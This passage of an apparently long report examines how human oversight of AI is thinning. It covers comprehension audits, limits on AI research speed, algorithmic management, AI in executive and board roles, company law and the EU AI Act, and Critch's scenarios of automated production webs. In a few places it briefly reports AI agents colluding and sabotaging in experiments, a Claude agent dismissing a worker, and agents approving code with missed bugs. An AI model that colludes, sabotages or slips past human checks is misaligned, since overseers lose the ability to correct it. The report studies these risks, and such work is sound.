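Bodkin and colleagues propose to test this understanding directly with what they call a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it in advance. The people responsible then have to explain it at a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI to answer. They get too little notice to learn it all beforehand, and the audit assesses what they understood when they approved the work.

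For every important part of the design, code and process, the standard requires at least one person on the team who can answer questions properly. They must also know the results well. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often no one in the field knows.

If a team fails, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team can show that it understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its right to release anything. Individuals should face no penalty, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

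In one fictional example, a team of five has software that runs many training experiments and passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 per cent of the code, and someone reviewed every change. The team explains the design well to an auditor, who then asks what happens to an experiment that stops early. The team leader answers that it drops out of the ranking, but the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the other experiments, so an unfinished one could rank first. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

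Auditors would not have to examine everything. If a share *f* of a company's work would fail and the auditors choose *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 25 per cent of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. That makes them good at their purpose, which is to detect when a company has widely lost track of its own work. They are much less good at finding rare gaps. If 5 per cent of the work would fail, 17 audits have only a 58 per cent chance of finding a failure, and it would take 90 to reach 99 per cent. Auditors can improve their odds by looking where the amount of code has jumped or review comments have mostly stopped.

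The audits themselves seem to take little of the company's time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, and the company's staff about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and arrange their access. Preparing would take longer, because staff would need to understand their work well enough to be audited. If a company is fast because its staff skip this step, the audits would slow it down considerably.

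No leading AI company has tried these audits yet, so nobody knows whether different auditors would give the same grades. Auditors who depend on a company for pay or access may be reluctant to fail it. Competition could also weaken the audits, as it weakens check-ins, which is why Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like governments to require them. There are precedents in other industries. Operators of American nuclear reactors, for instance, have to pass licensing examinations. But financial regulators, who expect banks to monitor their statistical models closely, left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance in 2026 because the technology was too new.

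### Limits on the speed of AI research

The limits AI companies have set for themselves mostly concern what AI can do or how fast research is going. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says its most serious threshold for AI self-improvement is reached when AI lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning.

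Applying that threshold has been difficult. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and people are known to misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR also thought the argument overlooked that research could accelerate a great deal before AI automated all of it.

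In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models at the time was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

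The estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so no measurement could have settled whether the true figure was above or below 2. A company that wants to carry on can use such evidence to conclude, for a long time, that the threshold has not yet been crossed. In this case, an outside reviewer with access to the private figures made that harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as their own employees. This access matters because the companies use their newest models for research long before releasing them, and rules that apply only on release don't cover that work. Neither promise includes testing what the staff understand, and a company could stay below every published speed limit while its engineers read less of the code each month.

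## What has happened to oversight in management

Anyone can look up who reviewed a change to an open-source program, but nobody counts how many business decisions a person has checked. The evidence from ordinary companies with human staff is less direct. It consists of figures on how many managers there are, surveys about the software they use, and a few exercises in which AI plays the executive. Discussions of this evidence often mix up three developments that affect oversight in different ways:

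| Development | Example | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer human managers | A company removes the layer between its team leaders and its directors | The remaining managers have more to check, even if the company uses no AI |
| AI that advises managers | Software suggests a rota and a manager approves it | People keep real authority only if they look into the advice |
| AI that decides | Software assigns the shifts by itself | People check afterwards, if at all |

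Each of these changes can happen without the others. A company may cut managers simply to save money, or buy advisory software for all its managers without cutting any. The software's advice effectively becomes the decision once managers accept it by default.

### What came of the old forecasts

In 1958 the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would transform management by the 1980s. On this view, middle managers mostly carry information between top managers and the people who do the work, so a computer that carries it faster lets top managers bypass them. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, compare the expected result to an hourglass, with a few middle managers rising to creative jobs at the top and most moving down to routine work near the bottom.

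Two years later the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. He expected that in much less than 25 years they would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". But he didn't conclude that companies would use them for everything. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, companies would have the computers make the investment decisions and leave the grievances to the executives.

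In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) thinks this part of the essay held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's prediction that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Simon's division of labour has mixed effects on oversight. Machines make the decisions with the most money at stake, but executives who hear grievances at least find out when something is going wrong.

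Middle managers did not disappear when predicted. In the mid-1960s, Klahr and Leavitt reported in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that computers had affected many routine jobs but had not swept away middle managers. They noted that 1986 was still twenty years away, so the prediction could yet come true. The management writer Peter Drucker recalled in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that middle management began a twenty-year boom just as experts were predicting its end. Yet by 1988, according to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, Drucker himself expected American companies to lose more than 60 per cent of their middle managers in the following decade.

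In *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, Scott Morton and Rockart (1983) found little evidence for the 1958 forecast almost a quarter of a century later, which did not surprise them. Companies had used computers first for accounting and then for tasks such as taking orders and controlling production, which sped up the paperwork without changing who made the decisions.

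In seven of the sixteen studies that Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed, computers reduced the number of middle managers or changed their work in ways that implied a reduction. In the other nine, computers did the opposite. One shoe manufacturer that computerised its planning ended up with 17 per cent fewer clerical staff and over 22 per cent more managers.

They argue that the outcome depends on who controls the computers and what the middle managers do. Top managers who control the computers use them to replace middle managers, especially those who mainly pass on information and make routine decisions. Middle managers who control the computers automate the dull parts of their own jobs, take on more interesting work and hire more people.

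The old forecasts failed partly because the machines could do little of a manager's job. That reason is much weaker now that software can read reports, answer questions and follow up on late work. But the point about control still applies, since a chief executive and a department head may buy the same AI system for opposite purposes.

### Software that assigns, monitors and rates workers

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "algorithmic management" for software that does all or part of a task that human managers traditionally did. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, which asked about 15 kinds of tool. Some instruct workers, for example by drawing up schedules. Others monitor things like working speed, location or the tone of phone calls, and a third group evaluates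 workers by setting targets or by rewarding and punishing performance. A summary, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the share of managers whose firms had such tools:

| | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
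| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures are high because the definition is broad. A system that only records working hours counts, and many of the tools don't use AI. The survey also combines software that advises with software that decides, so it doesn't show how often software makes the final decision. It does suggest that firms are more careful when more is at stake. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of managers said their firms had tools for rewarding good work, but only 14 per cent had tools for punishing poor work.

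American firms stand out for how many tools they use together. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools. A scheduling program alone is just an aid to the manager, but a firm whose software assigns, times and grades the work has automated most of a supervisor's day, and the supervisor sees the staff largely through the software's figures.

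About 60 per cent of managers who use the software said it improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, more speed and more freedom to decide for themselves. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out wrong. Another 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic, and just as many worried that it did not adequately protect workers' health.

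The same manager can hold both opinions and be right about both. Software may improve decisions on average even if its user doesn't know which ones it got wrong. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that manager has formal authority over the rota and the ratings, but the software has much of the real authority. The 60 per cent figure is also a judgement by people who may not be able to check it.

Nearly 90 per cent of managers said their firms had some safeguard, such as audits, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. Written guidelines were the most common and are among the cheapest, but a firm can have guidelines that nobody follows. The OECD says more research is needed on how well any of these measures work.

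Consultation could be more useful, because workers are often the first to notice a bad instruction. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, says in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63 per cent of firms claim to consult workers but mainly consult managers. It also points to evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have real influence over company decisions. We would expect a union body to stress this, but it fits the role of staff as a safeguard on the management-first route.

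The OECD published the survey in February 2025, before AI agents were common in offices. Newer evidence of software managing people with little human help is mostly anecdotal, such as the account of the San Francisco shop where Claude dismissed a worker.

### Fewer layers of managers

In a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consultancy Korn Ferry, around 41 per cent said their companies had trimmed management layers in the past year. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, cites this as a sign of a "Great Flattening". InternetUA's *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (2026) cites a Korn Ferry study of more than 16,000 workers in 11 countries, which found that 42 per cent of companies had cut management posts over two years.

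Both figures measure only the number of human managers, so they don't show whether AI took over the work, the remaining managers absorbed it or it stopped being done. The 41 per cent is also a share of employees, so a large company that restructures counts for more than a small one. Since the two figures cover different periods, they don't show that the cuts are speeding up.

Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites, is the clearest case of a company that credits AI for job cuts. It cut roughly a fifth of its workforce in 2026, while its revenue was at a record high. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that most of those who left were "measurers", his term for staff in middle management, finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition. He kept the "builders", such as engineers, and the salespeople.

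His list matters more for oversight than the size of the cut does. Internal auditors and lawyers exist largely to find out what the rest of the company is doing and object when it does something it shouldn't. Cloudflare may have lost nothing if AI now does that work as well as they did, but somebody needs to check the AI, and the people best able to do so have just left.

Goldman also mentions restructuring at Meta, Citigroup, CrowdStrike and GitLab, though only as cases that have added to debate about whether AI could speed up the trend. She reports that the flattening is still far from mainstream. The biggest changes are at technology companies with good digital systems, and most other organisations don't yet have the systems to automate coordination.

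In Germany, Volkswagen plans to remove more than 5,500 of its roughly 21,500 management posts by the end of the decade. Colliander (2026), in *Nu börjar AI även hota chefsjobben på storföretagen*, reports that Volkswagen's supervisory board approved this on 3 September as part of a restructuring plan, and that Deutsche Bahn and Bayer are removing whole levels of management. Colliander expects AI to hasten such cuts, which is a weaker claim than saying AI caused them. If Volkswagen's staff numbers and managers' working hours stayed the same, each remaining manager would be responsible for about a third more people and have about a quarter less time for each.

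Cost-cutting explains part of the trend. InternetUA lists it as a cause alongside AI and the desire to react faster and remove unnecessary administration. Executives also have a reason to exaggerate the role of AI, because investors would rather hear that a company is ahead in AI than that it hired too many managers. Financial distress is an unlikely explanation at Cloudflare, which had record revenue, but profitable companies also cut costs.

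The same confusion arose a generation ago. Nearly all of the 1,000 largest American companies claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 study by Pinsonneault and Kraemer, notes that people held computers responsible, even though earlier research had found that computers increased middle management. Its case study of a natural gas distributor shows why the causes are hard to separate. The company had computerised heavily and reduced its middle managers, but deregulation had also ended its near-monopoly in 1986 and its profits fell for several years, so it might have cut the managers even without computers.

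A thinner hierarchy has some advantages for oversight. Each layer of managers can delay or omit bad news, so a director with fewer layers below may learn more. Bret Greenstein, the chief AI officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that chief executives now know things as fast as anyone in the team and no longer need a "translator". Another executive estimated that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people, and said that software can now do the coordinating.

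A manager acting as a translator can also point out problems, though. A manager who tells the chief executive that sales are up may add that the sales team is promising things the factory can't deliver. Software can pass on such a warning only if someone has entered the problem or the records show it. In the Korn Ferry study, 39 per cent of employees said that a lack of managers left them feeling disoriented, and 55 per cent of managers reported exhaustion. Neither group seems well placed to question a machine's recommendations.

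Many leaders expect the cuts to continue, but few expect them to reach top executives. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group. As AI spreads, 38 per cent expected fewer middle managers and 36 per cent fewer frontline managers and project leaders, but only 4 per cent expected cuts among top executives. These are forecasts, and leaders may find it easier to imagine cuts to their subordinates' jobs than to their own.

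### AI in the executive's chair

In a Cambridge experiment, researchers tested whether AI could do a chief executive's job. Between February and July 2024, 344 people played a computer game in which each ran a car company. The players included students and senior executives at a South Asian bank, according to TechSpot's *Experiment shows AI can perform CEO job better*. They had to raise the company's market value and avoid being fired by a virtual board for as long as possible. The researchers compared the two best students and the two best executives with GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time.

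The model beat the human players on almost every measure. heise online's *AI as boss* describes how the model designed appealing cars at low cost and responded well to market signals. But the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. The game included sudden shocks modelled on events such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and the model handled them badly. The top executives also lost their jobs sooner than the students, so this weakness was not unique to AI.

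Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that researchers concluded AI cannot take on a chief executive's full responsibilities but can greatly improve strategic planning. Unlike the surveys, the study tested AI making decisions, but it did so in a game and compared only one model, GPT-4o, with four people. Two of the four researchers were from the firm that designed the game. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and might handle the game's shocks better.

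The virtual board is the most interesting part for oversight because it did what boards are supposed to do. It had clear targets, saw how the company was performing and dismissed a chief executive who missed the targets. But the game itself gave the board accurate figures. A real board that depended on an automated chief executive for its figures might not learn about a problem in time. The game's board also judged only results, so it could act only after the damage was done.

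A later experiment tested boards instead of chief executives. Researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton had human boards and a board of AI agents discuss the same business case, and evaluators rated both on eight criteria. INSEAD's *Can AI boards outperform human ones* reports that the AI board did significantly better on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusiveness of discussion and plans for carrying out the decision. The human boards lost focus, went round in circles and overlooked data. The AI board was weaker at building trust and showing empathy.

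This is a fair warning to human directors, who often get hundreds of pages to read before a meeting. However, a business case is an easy test for software because someone has already collected the relevant facts. Directors have the harder task of finding out what their papers leave out. The experiment also measured how good the discussion looked to evaluators and could not show what would have happened to the company.

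If AI boards become better than human ones, companies could use them to supervise an automated chief executive. An AI board might catch more errors than human directors, who get tired, provided it doesn't share the chief executive's blind spots. But the people whose wishes the company is supposed to follow would be two steps away from its decisions.

Real boardrooms still mostly use AI as an adviser or observer. International Holding Company, a large company in the United Arab Emirates, has AI observe its board, for example. Even this use raises the question of who is responsible. The Conference Board found that it is often unclear or inconsistent which leaders own AI-related decisions, a worry much like the one the OECD's mid-level managers put first. A company that hasn't settled who is responsible when AI gives advice will have more trouble settling it once the software acts on its own.

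### What the law requires of directors

Company law limits how far a company can automate its leadership. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, every director must be a natural person, and the model law that many other states follow has the same rule. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, an article about who should own AI systems that run by themselves, law professor Fagan (2026) finds this limit across American jurisdictions. Under the model law, shareholders can abolish the board if they all agree, but they then control the company themselves. The rule protects only formal authority, since a board of natural persons complies even if it approves whatever an AI system proposes.

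Under a second rule, which dates from the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts expect boards to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law. Directors can be personally liable if they make no such effort or knowingly ignore warnings. Liability is hard to prove, because the courts don't want to punish directors for every failure they could have prevented. The duty mainly concerns lawbreaking, and courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision that turns out badly. An automated strategy that is legal but slowly harms people would therefore seldom make directors liable.

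Fagan cites the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher for the view that boards delegating decisions to AI may also have to keep some power to overrule it. A board that has given up its check-ins can make little use of that power.

A limited liability company, a more flexible legal form than a corporation, may offer a way round the requirement for human directors. A person can set one up and sign an operating agreement that obliges it to do whatever an AI system specifies. The person then withdraws, leaving a company with no human members or managers. Under a uniform law, the company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Fagan notes that this provision is not mandatory. He thinks entities without human managers are probably illegal at present, though this form has a better chance than a partnership with no partners.

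### What the EU AI Act requires of employers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is more specific about people's role. It treats AI as high-risk when employers use it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to assign tasks on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their work. This covers many of the tools in the OECD survey, but not those that don't use AI.

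Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, disregard their output and stop them. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system.

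On paper, this requirement directly addresses the problem of managers who approve by default, because an employer cannot satisfy it by naming a supervisor who has neither the knowledge nor the power to object. The most important part, that the supervisor actually thinks about the decisions, is harder to enforce because an inspector can check a training certificate much more easily than a person's attention.

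The Act originally set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for employment systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, employers would have had more than three years after the law passed to install the software before they had to show that anyone was overseeing it. A ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025 and may rule out some tools that monitor the tone of calls.

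Workers have some protection in the meantime. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as dismissals. In the United States, where firms use these tools most heavily, the OECD describes a patchwork of state and local rules and enforcement by various agencies.

The AI Act's employment rules protect workers when software makes decisions about them, but they don't apply when software decides to open a factory, change suppliers or enter a new market. This gap matters for the management-first route because these are the decisions through which a company could drift away from what its board wants. Some of them may fall under other parts of the Act or other laws, but no part of the Act classifies business strategy itself as a high-risk use.

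### Why directors may stop checking anyway

Fagan expects board oversight to erode even if these laws stay as they are. He argues that owners hire managers with discretion because they can't foresee everything. A fixed instruction to buy materials at a certain price, for example, wouldn't account for a fall in the price or a supplier with a bad reputation. That discretion is worth less when software can work out the best decision as circumstances change.

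Fagan's main example is a company that prepares tax returns with software that reads new tax rules and updates itself. At first the board has to decide whether the software is accurate enough or whether human specialists should double-check it. If the software becomes better than the specialists, he argues, the directors can fulfil their duty without any human checking. They only need to make sure it stays better, which might take no more than confirming it is up to date.

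The law already lets managers rely on subordinates they have good-faith reasons to trust, and Fagan would extend this to algorithms. Accountants, for example, aren't expected to redo a calculator's sums by hand. Machines may also learn to monitor better than people do, so he thinks oversight will eventually erode, at least for tasks where machines perform better. Companies could also move the parts of their business that software can run by rules into separate entities.

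He accepts that there are limits. No corporation today has eliminated managers' discretion, and he thinks machines will not be able to work out all of a company's decisions as long as some changes cannot be foreseen. He expects boards to remain essential where people are still better than machines, or at least competitive with them.

The argument is persuasive about the incentives. A director who insisted on human checks that made results worse would have trouble justifying them to shareholders, and the law would not clearly require them. Oversight could therefore decline without any board breaking a rule or any competitor forcing the change.

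But the comparison with a calculator assumes that being better is easy to establish. Suppose human specialists make mistakes in 2,000 out of 100,000 tax returns and the software makes mistakes in 1,000, so the software is better by this measure. Customers and colleagues will keep finding some of the specialists' mistakes if those are scattered, but if the software's mistakes all come from misreading one rule, there may be no sign of trouble until the tax authority rejects a thousand returns at once. A board that looks only at past error rates would not know which kind of mistake it had.

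An outsider can check the answers on a tax return, but evaluating much of a chief executive's work first requires agreement on what counts as a good decision. To tell whether the software is still better than a human manager, directors would need people who can judge management, and companies are now removing many of the jobs in which people learn to do that.

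## Which route current AI adoption most resembles

Companies are losing oversight in both engineering and management, so the presence of AI in a department doesn't show which route a company is on. That depends on how many of the department's decisions AI makes. Most surveys measure only whether a company uses AI in a department at all, which makes management look more automated than it is.

### Where companies use AI

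The US Census Bureau counts the firms that use AI. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in 15 business functions, including finance, marketing, and research and development. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one function that winter. Those firms had 32 per cent of all employees, and 57 per cent of those firms used AI in three functions or fewer. *Census*, an article in Modern Distribution Management, lists the most common functions. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, also counts firms, and IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* gives their reasons for using AI, apparently in 2024.

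Anthropic counts sessions with its Claude models and sorts them by the kind of work people ask for. The table uses the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) and a separate count for Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, from *How people are using Claude Cowork* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Data | What it counts | Business side | Engineering side | Likely tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
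| Census Bureau | US firms that use AI | Sales and marketing 52%, strategy and business development 45% | IT operations 41% | Towards functions that every firm has |
| Eurostat | EU firms that use AI | Marketing and sales over 34%, administration over 27% | No comparable figure | Towards functions that every firm has |
| Economic Index | Claude sessions | Management 4% | Computing about 30% | Towards coding, a speciality of Anthropic's |
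| Claude Cowork | Sessions with the office agent | Business operations 33.4% | Software development 8.7% | Towards office work, since developers mostly use Claude Code |

The Census figures count firms, so a bakery that once asked a chatbot for a business plan counts as much as a bank whose agents write most of its code. Every firm has to find customers and make plans, but few write their own software. Strategy, which is part of management, could therefore be a common use of AI in these figures even if companies are not on the management-first route.

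Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and the new question covers any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts growth under the old wording at 3.9 percentage points in a year, or 68 per cent, which implies that just under 10 per cent of firms were using AI. Under the new wording the figure was about 18 per cent by the end of the year. Much of that jump probably comes from firms that use AI only outside production, such as a plumber who uses it to write advertisements.

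Eurostat's categories have had a similar effect. An older list in AllThatStats' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev.2 activity* includes managing the enterprise but neither software development nor R&D, so that survey could not have shown engineering in the lead. Another survey included R&D, and TechRound reports that it was a leading use among information and communication firms, at 41.3 per cent, while retailers mainly used AI for marketing and sales. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that overall use in the EU has since grown to 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees.

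Relative to the number of people employed in each field, Claude sessions on computing are about 13 times as common as sessions on management. Computing jobs make up 4 per cent of American employment and management jobs 7 per cent. Managers do use Claude, and were 23 per cent of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, but they seem to use it mostly for things other than managing.

Vendors' surveys need more caution. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that more than nine in ten of the organisations it surveyed use AI to help with coding, and 86 per cent use coding agents for production code. That sample can't be typical, because 18 per cent of American firms use AI for anything at all.

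Suppose that, of 100 firms, 50 ask AI about 2 per cent of their strategic decisions and 10 have it write 80 per cent of their code. In a survey, five times as many firms would report using AI for strategy as for coding. But on average across all 100 firms, AI would have a part in 1 per cent of strategic decisions and write 8 per cent of the code. Critch's story depends on these average shares rather than on how many firms use AI.

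The closest thing to a count of decisions comes from Anthropic, which used software to attribute each decision in a sample of Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. People made roughly 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. This is close to the middle of the engineering-first route, when software builds nearly everything and people decide what to build.

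### Why engineering came first

Code came first largely because computers can check it. Developers can train a model to program by having it attempt a task, running tests on the result and adjusting the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. If a test takes a minute, one computer can run more than 500,000 a year. Quarterly profit reports give a company only four results a year, and it is hard to say how much any one decision contributed to them.

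Programmers have also published enormous amounts of code, often with a record of each change and the discussion about it. Managers settle much of their work in conversation, and companies keep most of their written records of it private. More of this work may now be getting recorded. At Anthropic, work done in unrecorded meetings and direct messages has become "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", according to a company study that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. A company that records its meetings so that its AI agents can follow them is also collecting material that software could use to learn to manage.

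The people who build AI are mostly programmers. They can try a new coding tool as soon as it works, they can recognize bad results, and a better tool speeds up their own research. They would have to learn how a cement company works before they could automate its management.

Rules probably mattered least. Nobody needs a licence to write most software, and the EU AI Act lists hiring and dismissing people as high-risk uses, but not coding. But American firms, which face few such rules, also went furthest with code.

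AI agents are still weaker at judgement than at engineering. In the two case studies of open-ended AI research, agents did the engineering without help but fell short on the research, and leading models scored only 65 per cent on work from Epoch AI's staff. Research and management both involve choosing a direction, which no test can score within a minute.

Language models tend to favour their own output when they judge work. That would be a serious fault in a manager-assistant, whose job includes choosing between its own plan and someone else's.

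Experienced workers give a similar account. In Anthropic's survey, people with at least 15 years of work experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. The experienced workers were also especially likely to say that AI would never be able to build trust or manage people. They have an interest in believing this, but they also know parts of the job that newcomers haven't seen.

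### Coding agents move into the office

In the engineering-first route, the manager-assistant comes after the coding assistant. Anthropic released Claude Cowork 11 months after Claude Code. People who had never used a command line were already getting Claude Code to organise folders and write spreadsheet formulas, so the company put the same kind of agent behind an ordinary chat window. Use of Claude Code is moving in the same direction. Digital Today reports that, outside software jobs, its use has grown most among people in management, sales and law. Changes to existing code fell from 33 per cent of sessions in October 2025 to 19 per cent in April 2026.

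Most of this work is related to management but isn't management itself. The largest category of Cowork sessions includes combining scattered updates into one report, writing checklists for new employees and reconciling spreadsheets. In one of Anthropic's examples, a team lead makes a difficult decision and has Cowork make the slides that explain it. The category is also broad, since the classification has no separate categories for finance, marketing or human resources.

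Still, Leavitt and Whisler thought that most middle managers' job was to carry information upwards. A manager who knows the company only through reports compiled by software is in much the same position as the head of logistics who reads a dashboard.

Coding tools may also lead people to delegate more. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The score was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. A gap remained even when people used the same model in both, so the product seems to affect how much people delegate. If managers adopt tools designed like coding agents, they may start to give instructions and collect results as engineers now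 do.

### Agents that direct agents

At Anthropic, people still do most of what Critch's manager-assistant would do, and this work is taking up more of their day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The share of sessions in which staff build or monitor systems of agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent, and just reading what their agents produce would take non-technical staff half the working week.

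Agents spend 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Without the waiting, the sessions would take a fifth as long. Saving time was also the reason to replace the managers at the cement company, who took up 71 per cent of a project's time once software did the building.

Some of the waiting is for code approval, and companies can now buy a way to avoid it. According to Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship in November 2026 that lets agents review changes, fix problems and approve the result. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Lopopolo's group at OpenAI had to build such a system itself.

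Ordinary firms are some way behind. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Agents made coding more productive, but code review kept part of the gain from reaching the firms' output. Reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent more changes back. Bodkin and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer comments per line in open-source projects. Both findings can be true if each change has become much larger, and either way, reviewers at the 718 firms are still raising objections.

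Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that AI agents already cooperate efficiently when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble working together as long-term colleagues with different goals and no clear superior. A hierarchy with a manager-assistant on top is therefore easier to build than a team of equals.

It also matters which agent is responsible for safety. Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced collusion and sabotage as well as failures of coordination. A team could also go wrong because each agent leaves a problem to the others. At the cement company, the agent that wrote the scheduling program, the one that tested it and the one that reviewed it could each have left the brakes for another to deal with.

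A developer could have the manager-assistant ask about such things. But if it is a copy of the other agents, it may miss the same things they do. A person could ask instead, though that would mean more waiting.

### Deals between machines

Critch's engineering-first story also depends on software that negotiates for companies. Trading programs have made deals with each other for many years, as the flash crash showed, but they trade standard products under fixed rules. A company that buys steel or rents a factory has to negotiate quality, delivery and what happens when something goes wrong.

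Agents can handle some open-ended bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to find them a better one. Each agent interviewed its owner for about five minutes and then ranked ten books for them. The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and their lack of information about their owners was the main limit on the market. A company could give its agent far more information about what it wants than a person can in five minutes, but it could not always tell the agent which deals it would regret.

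Commercial trials have gone less smoothly. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an agent running a small shop to give away its whole stock, including a PlayStation and a live fish (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026). *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small AI-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt through ordinary coordination failures. Financial trouble could also push the agents towards harmful ways of making the money back. Companies that fail this easily could not yet keep a production web supplied.

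Agents support people who negotiate. Wilmers and colleagues report that each salesperson at Anthropic closes more sales than before, and that staff process more contracts. This speeds up one side's work on a deal, but people still have to agree to it.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect an economy of AI agents to emerge without anyone planning it and to be highly permeable, meaning that it trades freely with the human economy. A production web would have to become much less permeable, since its companies come to buy nearly everything from one another. Agents that shop on human markets are a step towards the economy Tomašev and colleagues expect, but they may never lead to Critch's production web.

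### The stories step by step

The table compares each step in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with the present. "Begun" means the step is under way in some companies or in experiments, but people still do most of the work elsewhere.

| Step | Story | Verdict | Where things stand in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers combine language processing with planning | Both | Happened | AI agents plan and carry out long tasks from plain-language requests |
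| Companies sell a coding assistant | Engineering first | Happened | Widespread among software developers |
| Engineers let software run their projects | Engineering first | Begun | Common at AI companies, while people still review changes at many other firms |
| The coding assistant sweeps through nearly every industry | Engineering first | Begun | Most American and European firms use no AI at all |
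| Companies that don't automate their software fall behind | Engineering first | Begun | AI companies feel strong pressure to hurry, with little sign of it deciding who survives elsewhere |
| Companies build negotiating software | Engineering first | Begun | Experiments, plus tools that help human salespeople |
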